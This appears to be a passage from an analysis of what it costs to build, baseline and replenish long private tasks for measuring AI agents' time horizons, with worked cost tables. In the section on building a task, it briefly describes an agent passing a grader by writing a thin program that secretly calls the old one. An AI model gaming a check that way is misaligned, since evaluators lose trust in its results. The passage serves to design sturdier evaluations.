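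This is a good argument for including tasks that require judgment, but nobody has published a doubling time for them, so a custodian cannot forecast how long they will last. They usually need human graders, and if every model fails them, the results cannot be used to rank the models or tell how close the best one is to succeeding. They also cannot replace the short-lived tasks, because some dangerous capabilities are easy to verify. METR's examples of easily verified work include finding security vulnerabilities, and a model that designs useless evaluations may still be able to break into a hardened network.

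## What does a long task with a human baseline cost to build?

METR reportedly expects models to outgrow its newest suite by July 2027, so a custodian who wants to keep measuring the leading models has to keep paying for new tasks. Each task's cost is made up of construction and human baselines. Construction includes designing the task, building the environment and grader, checking for shortcuts and doing trial runs. Custodians pay baseliners by the hour, so baselines cost more for longer tasks.

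Until recently, construction was the larger part of the cost. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, HCAST's lead author, said that creating the tasks was more expensive and difficult than baselining them. But the interview took place in September 2025, and the hardest tasks he described took people six to ten hours. He expected baselines to become pretty expensive once tasks took weeks or months.

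### Building the task

Suppose the invented shipping firm now wants its whole billing system rebuilt, a job that would take an experienced engineer 200 hours. The author first writes the instructions and decides what counts as success. Then somebody has to show that the job is possible. METR had someone complete each task in its 2025 suite at least once, according to Kwa and colleagues. Many of these people were METR staff, whose attempts METR did not count as baselines. This check is quick for the freight billing task, because the author planted the bug and knows the repair. For the rebuild, somebody has to write the new system, which could take as long as a baseline.

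The environment needs the old program, its database and several years of believable records. An author can save work by adapting an existing project. Rein likes such tasks because they are also more realistic, although METR still has to port them into its own framework. But a model may already have learned from the project.

The grader for freight billing checks 500 charges. For the rebuild, it also has to check refunds, monthly reports and recovery from a crash, and it must accept any sound design, not only the author's. Somebody then tries to pass the task without doing the work. An agent might write a thin new program that secretly calls the old one, which would get every charge right. The author would have to block that and look for the next trick. A founder who sells training tasks said that checking a task for such exploits takes "many many iterations".

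In the trial runs, models attempt the task so the custodian can see how hard it is and find remaining faults. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on one of its simulated networks. At $15 per million tokens, a full-length attempt would cost $1,500, and eight would cost $12,000. These estimates are probably too high, because most of the tokens an agent processes are input, which is cheaper than output. The custodian can avoid exposing the task at this stage by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but a weaker model will probably find fewer of the shortcuts.

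People who have built these tasks disagree about how burdensome the work is. A lead author on METR's 2025 paper later wrote that the team did as little as it could because construction and baselining were both so expensive. But someone who contributed a roughly 20-hour task to METR called it pretty easy. That contributor had been making similar things as an unpaid hobby for five years, and a custodian cannot count on finding many such people.

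### What developers pay for training tasks

The best price information comes from AI developers, who buy tasks to train their models. For an article published by Epoch AI in January 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at developers and at companies that sell to them. Several agreed that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

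Some environments cost far more than the tasks that run in them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that a copy of a website costs about $20,000. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks, so it would add only $1,000 to the cost of each task for a developer who wants 300, but $30,000 for a custodian who wants ten. The custodian could spread the cost by writing more tasks, but they would all belong to one family, so they would provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks.

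Developers' spending on computing helps explain these prices. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task during a training run and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $480. If the developer reuses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on computing, so buying a worse task to save a few hundred dollars makes little sense. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still below that. Erdil and colleagues have an interest in high prices because their company, Mechanize, builds training tasks.

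### Why a sealed task costs more

A developer can often show that a training task is possible by having a model complete it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts, or once in 64 or 128, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability needs a task that current models fail, so only a person can show that the task is possible. One founder made the same point about training tasks, saying that a pass rate of zero is a worry unless another annotator has solved the task without help.

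Faults in a task also matter more to an evaluator than to a developer. A developer that trains on thousands of tasks can probably tolerate a few bad ones, whereas a handful of tasks changed METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. The evaluator therefore has reason to spend more on checking each task. Developers care about faults too, since Barber and Denain's interviewees regard resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality.

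Vendors can sell the same task to several developers, so they charge more for exclusive rights. Two founders said independently that these cost four to five times as much. If the usual range of $200 to $2,000 refers to shared tasks, an exclusive one would cost $800 to $10,000. A custodian that builds its own tasks doesn't have to pay this premium, since it covers lost sales rather than extra work. Even with exclusive rights, a purchased task wouldn't be fully private, because the vendor's staff would know the solution.

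The survey is therefore a rough guide to the cost of building fairly short tasks, but not tasks with long human baselines. At $150 an hour, $2,000 buys about 13 hours of work.

### What METR's baselines took

The human times in METR's 2025 paper come from over 800 baseline attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR employees made 249 of these attempts and succeeded in 236. Their tasks take only seconds, so nearly all the hours went into the other 558 attempts, on HCAST and RE-Bench. Those attempts averaged about four and a half hours each, and 286 of them (51%) succeeded.

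An appendix that covers only HCAST lists the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts, a success rate of 62%. The difference is probably due to RE-Bench, whose baseliners had no target score to reach. By either count, METR needed almost nine hours of human work per success. 21 of the 169 tasks still had no human baseline, so METR had to estimate their times.

Rein thought the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands, but was unsure of the exact amount. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Rein's estimate is plausible, since if METR paid that minimum for all 2,529 hours, the total would be about $126,000 before bonuses.

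Many of the failures may have resulted from how METR paid people. Baseliners received bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, so someone who was stuck could often expect to earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task. Other baseliners lacked the right expertise or stopped for reasons METR could not determine. Success rates were often below 50% on the longer tasks. Although METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about an hour and a half for them, which they consider artificially low.

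RE-Bench instead gave each baseliner a fixed eight hours to get the best score possible, which makes costs easier to predict. METR then set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Nobody could fail, so every attempt contributed to the result. This method suits tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, but it measures what people achieve in a given time rather than how long they need to finish. METR also let these baseliners use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

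The cost of baselines has also influenced which tasks METR includes. Very few of its tasks punish a single mistake, and Kwa and colleagues say this was partly to keep down the expected cost of baselining. In a realistic version of the rebuild, an agent that accidentally deleted the shipping firm's only copy of its records would fail, and so would a human baseliner who did the same, perhaps after 150 paid hours. Leaving out such risks lowers the cost of the baseline but makes the task less realistic.

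### Who will spend five weeks on a test?

An attempt at the rebuild would take five full-time weeks. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks this long, because many would have to quit their jobs. An attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, but the people who accept that rate may not be the ones the custodian needs.

In another METR study, on whether AI speeds up software developers, METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write that they believe the cut affected which developers participated. An even bigger problem was that some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Baselines face the same difficulty, since HCAST baseliners could not use certain AI tools and METR discarded attempts that broke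 the rule. The more programmers rely on AI, the more a custodian may have to pay them to work without it for five weeks.

The custodian also has to enforce the rule. METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio and reviewed the recordings by hand. If a baseliner pasted part of the rebuild into a hosted chatbot, the attempt would no longer measure unaided human time, and the task would also reach an AI developer. Vendors of training tasks have a similar problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking that they had done the work themselves.

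Labour with a lower hourly rate can also cost more in total if it is slow. METR gave real problems from one of its own software projects to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. On one problem, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81. The maintainer's work would cost about $29 at $350 an hour, and the contractor's would cost about $68 at $50 an hour. A custodian can't just hire maintainers, though, because a baseline is meant to measure how long a skilled newcomer takes.

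A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, estimated that two baselines for each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the baselines in METR's 2025 paper, and would easily cost over $1 million. That is at least $312 an hour. At $50 an hour, the same work would cost $160,000, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the tasks require specialists, which seems reasonable for tasks meant to challenge the best models. The estimate appears to leave out failed attempts. If half of all attempts failed after the full 32 hours, the custodian would need 6,400 hours and over $2 million.

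Tasks of 32 hours would also be too short, since a model with a 40-hour horizon passes them 56% of the time, assuming a slope of 1. Two human baselines for each of fifty 200-hour tasks would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's newest suite are estimates, so METR has mostly avoided this expense there.

### The price of one 200-hour baseline

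Suppose the custodian pays between $200 and $350 an hour, a range that includes the rate implied by the METR researcher's estimate. One attempt at the rebuild then costs $40,000 to $70,000. To get the cost of a success, the custodian has to add the expected cost of failures. Let w be the hourly rate, t the length of a successful attempt in hours, s the share of attempts that succeed, and f the length of a typical failed attempt as a fraction of t. The custodian can expect (1 − s)/s failures for each success, so

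expected cost of one success = w × t × (1 + f × (1 − s) / s)

If half of all attempts fail and the failed attempts run to full length, s is 0.5 and f is 1. The cost doubles to between $80,000 and $140,000.

This failure rate comes from much shorter tasks, and the rate at 200 hours could be quite different. METR's success rates fell as tasks got longer, and if only a quarter of attempts succeeded, each success would cost $160,000 to $280,000. But a professional on a five-week contract has no other task to move on to, and the custodian would presumably choose that person more carefully. The custodian could also check progress each week and end hopeless attempts early. If half of the attempts failed, and the custodian ended those halfway through on average, each success would cost $60,000 to $105,000.

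Budgeting for the average cost is also not enough, because with a success rate of one half, the first two attempts both fail a quarter of the time. For at least a 90% chance of a success, the custodian needs enough money for four attempts, which is $160,000 to $280,000 if they all run to full length.

A single success still gives only a rough estimate of how long the task takes. ErnestScribbler's analysis implies that people's times on the same task typically vary by a factor of about 2.3. If this also holds at 200 hours, one success of that length puts the typical time between about 87 and 460 hours, within one standard error either way. Two successes that average 200 hours narrow the range to 111 to 360 hours, and four narrow it to 132 to 303 hours.

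It may be better to spend the money on more tasks than on more baselines for each task. Errors in individual tasks partly cancel out across a suite, and when ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for the horizons became only 14% wider. This doesn't apply when an evaluator's conclusion depends on one particular task.

### The whole bill

The table adds up the costs of freight billing and the rebuild. The construction hours are assumptions, since METR and AISI do not seem to have published a breakdown of them. Builders cost $150 an hour, the rate METR originally paid developers in its productivity study. Each task gets two successful baselines, half of all attempts run to full length and fail, and baseliners earn $200 to $350 an hour. Staff watch the recordings at eight times normal speed.

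| Part | Freight billing (6 hours) | Billing rebuild (200 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Design and instructions | 8 hours: $1,200 | 40 hours: $6,000 |
| Reference solution | 6 hours: $900 | 200 hours: $30,000 |
| Environment | 20 hours: $3,000 | 80 hours: $12,000 |
| Grader | 12 hours: $1,800 | 60 hours: $9,000 |
| Search for shortcuts | 12 hours: $1,800 | 60 hours: $9,000 |
| Trial runs, with computing | 6 hours: $1,500 | 40 hours: $18,000 |
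| **Construction** | **$10,200** | **$84,000** |
| Baselines (four attempts) | $4,800–8,400 | $160,000–280,000 |
| Review of recordings | 3 hours: $450 | 100 hours: $15,000 |
| **Total** | **$15,450–19,050** | **$259,000–379,000** |

For freight billing, the baselines and their review make up between a third and a half of the total cost, which is consistent with Rein's remark that creating tasks was the most expensive part. For the rebuild, they make up 68 to 78%, and would still make up more than half if every construction step took twice as many hours. The split depends more on the baseliners' pay. If the custodian could find suitable people for less than about $86 an hour, construction would be the larger part, as it is for freight billing.

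One such task would cost more than all of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein also worked on. GPQA cost about $100,000 to build, which shocked many academics in 2024.

### The calendar

Money can shorten the work only up to a point. Two full-time builders could finish the 480 hours of construction in six weeks if they divided the work perfectly. A successful baseline then takes five weeks full time, or 20 weeks if the baseliner has a job and can spare only ten hours a week. If full-time baseliners work one after another and half of them fail after the full five weeks, the first success comes after ten weeks on average, so the task would be ready after 16 weeks, not counting recruitment or repairs. AISI needed five months to build and secure its hardest simulated network.

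The custodian can save time by starting four baseliners at once. There is then a 94% chance that at least one succeeds within five weeks, in which case the task is ready after 11 weeks instead of 16. The four attempts cost $160,000 to $280,000, twice the average cost of hiring one person at a time, though they produce about two successes. Starting everyone together also puts more money at risk if the task has a fault. If the baseliners discovered after 150 hours each that the instructions contradicted the grader, the custodian would have spent $120,000 to $210,000 on attempts that it might have to repeat, four times as much as with one baseliner.

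If the leading model's horizon is 40 hours when construction begins and doubles every 3.6 months, then with a slope of 1 the model would pass the rebuilt task about 25% of the time after 11 weeks and 29% after 16. Even on the 11-week schedule, an evaluator who needs a pass rate of at most 20% to rule out a capability could never use the task for that purpose.

To keep the pass rate at 20% after 16 weeks, the author would have had to plan a task of about 325 hours from the start. Each attempt would then cost $65,000 to $114,000 and take eight weeks instead of five. The task would therefore be ready later, and the leading model's horizon would have grown further by then.

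## Can tasks and baselines be replaced more cheaply?

By the estimates above, a 200-hour task with two human baselines costs at least $259,000 and loses value while the baseliners are still working on it. A custodian could spend less by reusing old tasks, generating new ones with software, taking tasks from real work or open research problems, or estimating human times instead of measuring them.

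### Variants of an old task

The custodian could alter the freight billing task in three ways. A surface change renames the firm, files and functions but keeps the same bug. A parameter change replaces the tariffs and shipments, or moves the faulty cut-off from midnight to 6 a.m. A structural change puts a different fault into the same program, such as rounding currency conversions wrongly.

A model that has learned the midnight repair will pass a surface variant, and probably a parameter variant too, since the same repair works with a different number. So once a developer knows the task family, a surface variant can detect only word-for-word recall, and a parameter variant shows only that the model can apply a known method. A structural variant still tests debugging, although the model may already be familiar with the program.

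Unfortunately, the variants that save the most are the least useful for measuring agents. For a renamed copy of freight billing, the custodian can reuse everything except the trial runs, which saves about 90% of the cost. A new fault needs its own instructions, reference solution, search for shortcuts and baselines, so keeping the environment and half of the grader saves 20 to 25% on freight billing and only 4 to 6% on the 200-hour rebuild.

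Each variant also has to remain a fair test. Checking this by running the reference solution can mislead, as Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) show in *What Counts as the Same Task?*. They made 96 versions of 16 small office tasks, simple enough for a program to search every route to the goal. The reference solution failed on 32 versions that another approved route could still complete, and succeeded on 16 in which the task itself had changed. The check was therefore wrong on half the versions, though that rate depends on the mix of changes they chose. They propose writing a "contract" for each task that lists the facts that define it, the permitted edits and what counts as finishing. A program then checks every variant against the contract before any agent runs.

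Variants are often harder than the originals, but the added difficulty isn't always useful. In *Capture the Flags*, a study with a co-author at AISI, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made 24 versions of each of 16 public security challenges and tested 13 model configurations on them. The models solved the originals in 98.0% of attempts and the renamed versions in 97.3%. Adding redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments together lowered the success rate to 64.0%, and applying a tool that encrypts text and compresses code lowered it to 28.4%.

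In 97.9% of the failures, the model ran out of its 200,000 tokens before finding the answer. The harder versions therefore mostly measured how much clutter a model could work through on a fixed token budget, and a larger budget would probably recover some of the lost performance. Each challenge kept the same underlying weakness, so the variants tested no new security skill. Renaming hurt performance more in the SWE-bench experiment described earlier, possibly because SWE-bench uses large, famous projects, while these challenges were small programs that models could already solve reliably.

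In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code around 54 public repair tasks without changing what it did. For each task, they ran each agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 rewritten copies. The average pass rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. A small set of tasks accounted for most of the effect.

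That design implies about 17,000 runs, so variants move some of the cost from writing tasks to running them. With private tasks, every run on a hosted model also exposes the task again. When a copy contained too many decoys, agents frequently noticed and restored the original code from the version history, so a custodian should delete that history first.

Other tools change more than the wording. *AgentPerturb* (2026) can remove an error trace from a bug report, add the history of an unrelated bug, or make a tool's description wrong. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) lets users adjust the length and difficulty of its tasks. These changes are cheap, but they alter the work a person would have to do, so the old human baseline no longer applies.

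### Finer scores for old tasks

Sometimes the custodian can keep using an old task by scoring it in a better way. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of their saturation came from pass/fail grading. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the top ten agents tie when graded on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores still separate them.

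Suppose the shipping firm wants a faster billing program, and the reference version takes 80 seconds. One agent's program takes 40 seconds and another's takes 10. Both pass a test that requires only an improvement, although one is twice as fast as the reference and the other is eight times as fast. Hu's score uses the logarithm of such ratios, with limits at the extremes and dated reference results. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests did not score.

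If the custodian has kept the old runs, rescoring them costs very little and does not expose the tasks any further. Rescoring helps rank models, but it does not help rule out a capability that the leading models already have. METR's time horizons also need a pass mark, so a series of graded scores cannot simply continue the old trend.

### Building tasks from working programs

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) automated much of the construction of 30 tasks. They begin with a working scientific or engineering program and choose which of its inputs to vary. They run the program on a range of scenarios, show the agent the inputs and outputs of six, and hide three others. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, and it gets partial credit in six stages.

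To apply this to the shipping firm, the custodian would start from a working billing program. The custodian would vary the weight, route and departure time, give the agent six sets of shipments with their correct charges, and grade the agent's program on three more sets. The original program calculates all the correct charges, so nobody has to write a reference solution or work them out by hand.

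Every task must pass three checks. The reference program must earn full marks on all the hidden scenarios each time it runs. The starting files must leave enough undone that the agent cannot succeed with a trivial patch or by copying. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares the instructions with the grader to see whether the instructions give the agent enough information without revealing the answers.

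None of these checks requires a person to solve the task from the evidence the agent gets. If none of the six sets contained a shipment that crossed midnight, nobody could infer the midnight surcharge, yet the reference program would still get full marks. The language model might notice the gap, but a human attempt would be better evidence that the task can be solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also one of the 15 models tested. Doing the same on a private suite would show a model the grader before testing it.

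The automated tasks were also easier for the best model. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of the 30, in a median of 26 minutes, but only 13 of the 47 other tasks, nearly all of them from the older, individually designed set. Of the 24 tasks in the benchmark that no model solved, only four were automated. One likely reason is that an agent can check its work against the six examples and keep correcting it. METR has found that agents do best when progress is easy to verify. The automated tasks can still rank weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18, and no other model solved more than nine.

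Li and colleagues describe building tasks by hand as costly but give no price for either method. The pipeline probably saves most of the work on the reference solution and grader, but it doesn't measure how long a task takes a human. If the starting program is public, a model may also have been trained on it.

### Evaluations designed by agents

METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November 2026 update, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. This suggests that agents cannot yet take over designing a custodian's tasks.

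This result is consistent with the success of the reconstruction pipeline, where people chose the programs and a fixed recipe, and the programs provided the right answers. Someone who designs an evaluation from scratch has to decide which skill matters, foresee the shortcuts and judge what a pass would prove, and software can't easily check those decisions.

Agents can also make mistakes when they write the reference answers. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) used unpublished variants of GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. A language-model agent produced the answers by majority vote, and the researchers corrected the errors they found. They acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, especially for tasks that turned out to be impossible. Such errors are particularly harmful to an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability, because if most of the votes go to the same wrong answer,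 the grader will mark a better model's correct answer as wrong.

If a custodian uses a hosted agent to build a private task, the agent's developer receives the instructions, grader and solution before the first test. An open-weight model on the custodian's own machines would avoid this, but it would probably design weaker tasks.

### Real work and live submissions

Real work supplies ready-made tasks, often with a person's solution and a record of how long it took. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published from its own research. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. An outside evaluator would struggle to collect tasks like these. They are private from the public but not from OpenAI, which already has the files and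 the solutions.

The results are also hard to connect to older ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with estimates extrapolated from METR's trend. The extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. That probably explains part of the gap, but the companies also chose different tasks and may have defined success differently. A custodian that switched to real work could mistake the change of tasks for a large drop in ability.

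A live stream replaces the fixed suite altogether. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, describe a system in which users submit computer tasks, two agents attempt each one at the same time, and someone picks the better result without knowing which agent produced it. A task counts as contaminated if it existed before the later of the two agents' training cutoffs. New tasks pass this test automatically, because a deployed agent has already finished training. The freshness of the whole ranking is

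F(α) = weight of judgments on tasks no older than α / weight of all judgments

With 20 equally weighted tasks a week for a year, F for four weeks is 80 / 1,040, or 7.7%. For a fixed suite written a year ago, it is zero. A low F means that most of the ranking reflects what users wanted months ago. It does not mean that the ranking is contaminated, because every task was new when the agents attempted it.

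A new submission can still resemble an old one. CoArena's duplicate check compares a task only with the same user's recent submissions, so it could miss nearly identical requests from two users. The system also turns failed runs into training environments, and practice on those could help an agent with similar tasks later. Kovuru and Jannu, who make CoArena, give only illustrative or simulated figures, so nobody yet knows how well it resists contamination in use.

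Without a fixed set, two models tested six months apart face different tasks, and the custodian can compare them only through shared opponents. A rating also measures which result people preferred, not how long a person would need to do the work. Judges can reject both results, which gives a rough sign of absolute quality. Users also choose the tasks, so they may never submit one that tests the dangerous capability an evaluator wants to rule out.

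### Unsolved problems

An open research problem has no known solution to leak. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* website lists a set of open mathematics problems among Epoch AI's benchmarks. If a model solves one and experts or a proof checker confirm the answer, the model is very unlikely to have memorised it, unless somebody had already solved the problem without publishing the solution.

A failure is much less informative, because the problem may be far beyond any person or may have no solution of the kind requested. These problems also have no human baseline. If specialists have spent 2,000 hours on a problem without solving it, its human time is probably longer than that, but METR's formula requires a specific time. Each problem can also serve as a fair test only once, because later models can learn the solution after somebody publishes it.

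Optimisation problems are a partial exception. If nobody knows the cheapest set of routes for 400 ships, the custodian can ask a model to beat the best known plan, and any better plan becomes the next target. The same problem can then distinguish between several generations of models, though a model that has seen the record plan starts with an advantage.

### Estimates instead of baselines

The largest saving on long tasks comes from having an expert estimate the completion time instead of hiring baseliners. If an expert charging $350 an hour spent two days estimating how long the billing rebuild would take, the estimate would cost $5,600, compared with $80,000 to $140,000 for one successful baseline when half of the attempts fail. It would also avoid showing the task to the four or so people who would otherwise attempt it.

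Estimates are only somewhat less precise than baselines. METR found that 80% of individual baselines fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. If the rebuild takes 200 hours, most baselines would fall between 67 and 600 hours, and most estimates between 50 and 800.

METR treats the errors as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for one baseline and 1.05 for one estimate. Averaging n independent measurements divides the standard deviation by √n, so averaging two independent estimates would reduce it to 0.74, slightly better than one baseline, at a cost of $11,200.

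Estimates are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Two experts who both forget how long it takes to test a billing system will both guess too low. METR's figure for estimates also comes from completed tasks, so estimates for five-week tasks that nobody has finished could be less accurate.

Noise in the estimates can also bias the result. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that people overestimated. If the rebuild takes 50 hours, not 200, its useful life under the formula falls from 8.4 months to 1.2, assuming a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. Overestimates among the longest tasks also make the best models' 50% horizons too long. The 80% horizons tend to be too short because they are more sensitive to long tasks that people underestimated.

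METR tried two corrections. The simpler one caps every task length at 8 hours, which lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The other, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds more noise to the task lengths. METR made 200 noisy copies of the data at each noise level, recalculated the horizons and measured how they changed as the noise increased. It then extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise.

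For leading models, correcting for noise with SIMEX suggests that the 50% horizon should be about 30% shorter, but METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The 80% horizon should perhaps be 20% longer, with a plausible range of 0 to 50%. For models released before Claude Opus 4.5, noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizon. Noise matters most when a model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, where custodians also rely most on estimates.

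The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the confidence intervals became only 14% wider. It also counted failed human attempts, which METR's correction leaves out, and this made the horizons longer. If METR's correction and this one both applied in full to the same model, a 30% reduction followed by a 28 to 47% increase would leave its horizon between 10% shorter and 3% longer. This near-cancellation is only suggestive, because the two analyses use different methods.

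The doubling time barely changed in that reanalysis, so estimates seem adequate for following a trend. An exception might arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best baseliners, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical programmer, and progress on them would look slower. Estimates could also distort the trend if experts misjudge long projects more than short ones.

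Agreement between benchmarks is only somewhat reassuring. A critic quoted by Transformer points out that many other time horizons are also based on annotators' guesses, so they may share the same errors.

Even with better human times, tasks of the same length would still vary widely in difficulty. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that accounting for this variation would make 80% horizons roughly ten times shorter but move forecasts by no more than about a year. This does not directly contradict METR's 20% increase, which comes from correcting errors in the recorded times and does not account for that variation.

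The custodian does not need human completion times for ranking. Fithian used item response theory to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. The only expense is running the models, but the method does not give difficulty in hours and cannot measure how hard a task is if every model fails it.

The table compares these savings. The percentages are based on the cost estimates for freight billing and the 200-hour rebuild. Entries without figures are judgments.

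| Economy | Saving | Remaining exposure risk | Loss of comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface variant | About 90% | High, since the old solution still works | Small, unless the rewriting adds difficulty |
| Parameter variant | Slightly less than for a surface variant | High for the method, lower for exact answers | Small if the human time stays the same |
| Structural variant | 20–25% for freight billing, 4–6% for the rebuild | Moderate, since the program is familiar | Moderate; needs a new human time |
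| Finer scoring | Nearly the whole cost of a new task | No new exposure if old runs survive | Breaks the pass/fail trend |
| Task built from a working program | Much of the construction, but no baselines | High if the program is public or a hosted model reviews the grader | Large; a new kind of task that models may outgrow sooner |
| Evaluation designed by an agent | Little so far | High with a hosted agent | Large, with no human time |
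| Real work | Most of the construction, sometimes the baseline | Total for a developer's own work | Large; internal horizons are far shorter |
| Live submissions | Construction and baselines, but not runs or judging | Low on the first run, high afterwards | Large; no fixed set or human times |
| Unsolved problem | Reference solution and baselines | Very low until someone solves it | Nearly total; one use and no human time |
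| Estimated human time | About two thirds to three quarters for the rebuild | Lower, since no baseliners see the task | Small for trends, larger for a single model's horizon |

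## How large a reserve and budget does replenishment need?

To keep a suite the same size, a custodian has to finish new tasks as fast as old ones expire. If the suite has N tasks and each stays useful for L months, the custodian needs N/L new tasks a month. If each task takes B months to build, about N × B/L tasks are under construction at any time.

A set of 50 long tasks with a useful life of 8 months needs 75 new tasks a year. If each takes 6 months to build, about 38 will be under construction at any time. At an assumed $100,000 each, the new tasks cost $7.5 million a year. The $100,000 figure is roughly what the 200-hour billing rebuild would cost if the custodian used two expert estimates instead of human baselines. The last column of the table uses the earlier estimate of $259,000 to $379,000 for a rebuild with two successful baselines.

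| Useful life | New tasks a year | Under construction | Yearly cost at $100,000 a task | Yearly cost with two baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 150 | 75 | $15 million | $39–57 million |
| 8 months | 75 | 38 | $7.5 million | $19–28 million |
| 12 months | 50 | 25 | $5 million | $13–19 million |
| 16 months | 38 | 19 | $3.8 million | $10–14 million |
| 24 months | 25 | 13 | $2.5 million | $6–9 million |

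Eight months is close to the 8.4 months forecast earlier for 200-hour tasks. Depending on the doubling time, that forecast ranged from 4.9 months, which would require 122 new tasks a year, to 11.4 months, which would require 53. An evaluator who only wants to rank models could use the tasks for about 16 months and pay half as much. Tasks of this length would be impractical for ruling out a capability, because they last 1.2 months for that purpose and the custodian would need 500 a year.

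Finding enough people may be harder than finding the money. At 480 hours per task, building 75 tasks a year would take 36,000 hours, the work of about 20 full-time builders. Getting two successful baselines per task would take another 60,000 hours if half of all attempts fail. By comparison, all the baselines in METR's 2025 paper took 2,529 hours. METR's January 2026 update, about ten months later, added a net 17 tasks of at least 8 hours. At that rate, a custodian would add about 20 long tasks a year rather than the 75 assumed above.

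### Each generation has to be longer

The calculation assumes that a new task still has eight months of life when the custodian first uses it. But models keep improving during the six months of construction, so the author has to aim 14 months ahead. If the leading model's horizon is 40 hours when work begins and doubles every 3.6 months, the task has to take a person

40 × 2^(14/3.6) ≈ 590 hours

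A 590-hour task takes about 15 working weeks. A task begun a year later would have to be ten times as long, roughly 6,000 hours. At $200 an hour, one baseline attempt would cost $118,000 for the first task and $1.2 million for the second.

A flat budget is realistic only if the cost of a task stops rising with the time it takes a human to complete. Expert estimates of that time help, but somebody still has to show that a 6,000-hour task can be done. The custodian could also choose tasks that are harder for models than others of the same length, such as those requiring strategic judgment. The $7.5 million figure is unlikely to hold for more than a year at the current pace of progress.

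### What cheaper tasks save

Variants save less here than their price suggests, because they saturate at the same time as the original task. A renamed copy of the billing rebuild would cost about $18,000, mostly for trial runs. It could replace the original if that task leaked word for word, but not if it had become too easy for models.

Putting a new fault in the same program reuses the environment and half of the grader, which saves about $16,500 per task. If expert estimates replace baselines, this reuse would lower the cost of 75 tasks from $7.1 million to $5.9 million a year. The new tasks would need to be harder than the ones they replace.

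Finer scoring lengthens the useful life of the custodian's existing tasks. If it kept a suite useful for ranking for 16 months instead of 8, the custodian would need half as many new tasks.

### What a reserve costs

A reserve lets the custodian replace exposed tasks immediately after a leak, but it does not protect against saturation, because models outgrow tasks in reserve as quickly as tasks in use. A custodian who keeps R finished tasks in reserve therefore has to build (N + R)/L tasks a month.

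Adding a reserve of 25 tasks to the suite of 50 raises the number of new tasks needed each year from 75 to about 113, and the annual cost from $7.5 million to $11.3 million. If the custodian always releases the oldest reserved task next, each task stays sealed for 2.7 months and is in use for 5.3 months. If tasks expired only through exposure, the same reserve would have a one-time cost of $2.5 million and last indefinitely.

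If a developer trains on logs containing all 50 tasks, a custodian without a reserve would need four months to get back to 25 usable tasks and eight to get back to 50. With the reserve, it would have 25 at once and 50 in under three months. But if such a leak has a 10% chance each year, the custodian spends an average of $37.5 million on the reserve for every leak it covers. That is hard to justify unless the suite informs very important decisions. A smaller reserve could still be worthwhile for checking suspicious scores, which takes about 25 parallel tasks when the suspected effect is as large as 40 percentage points.

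### Rationing exposure

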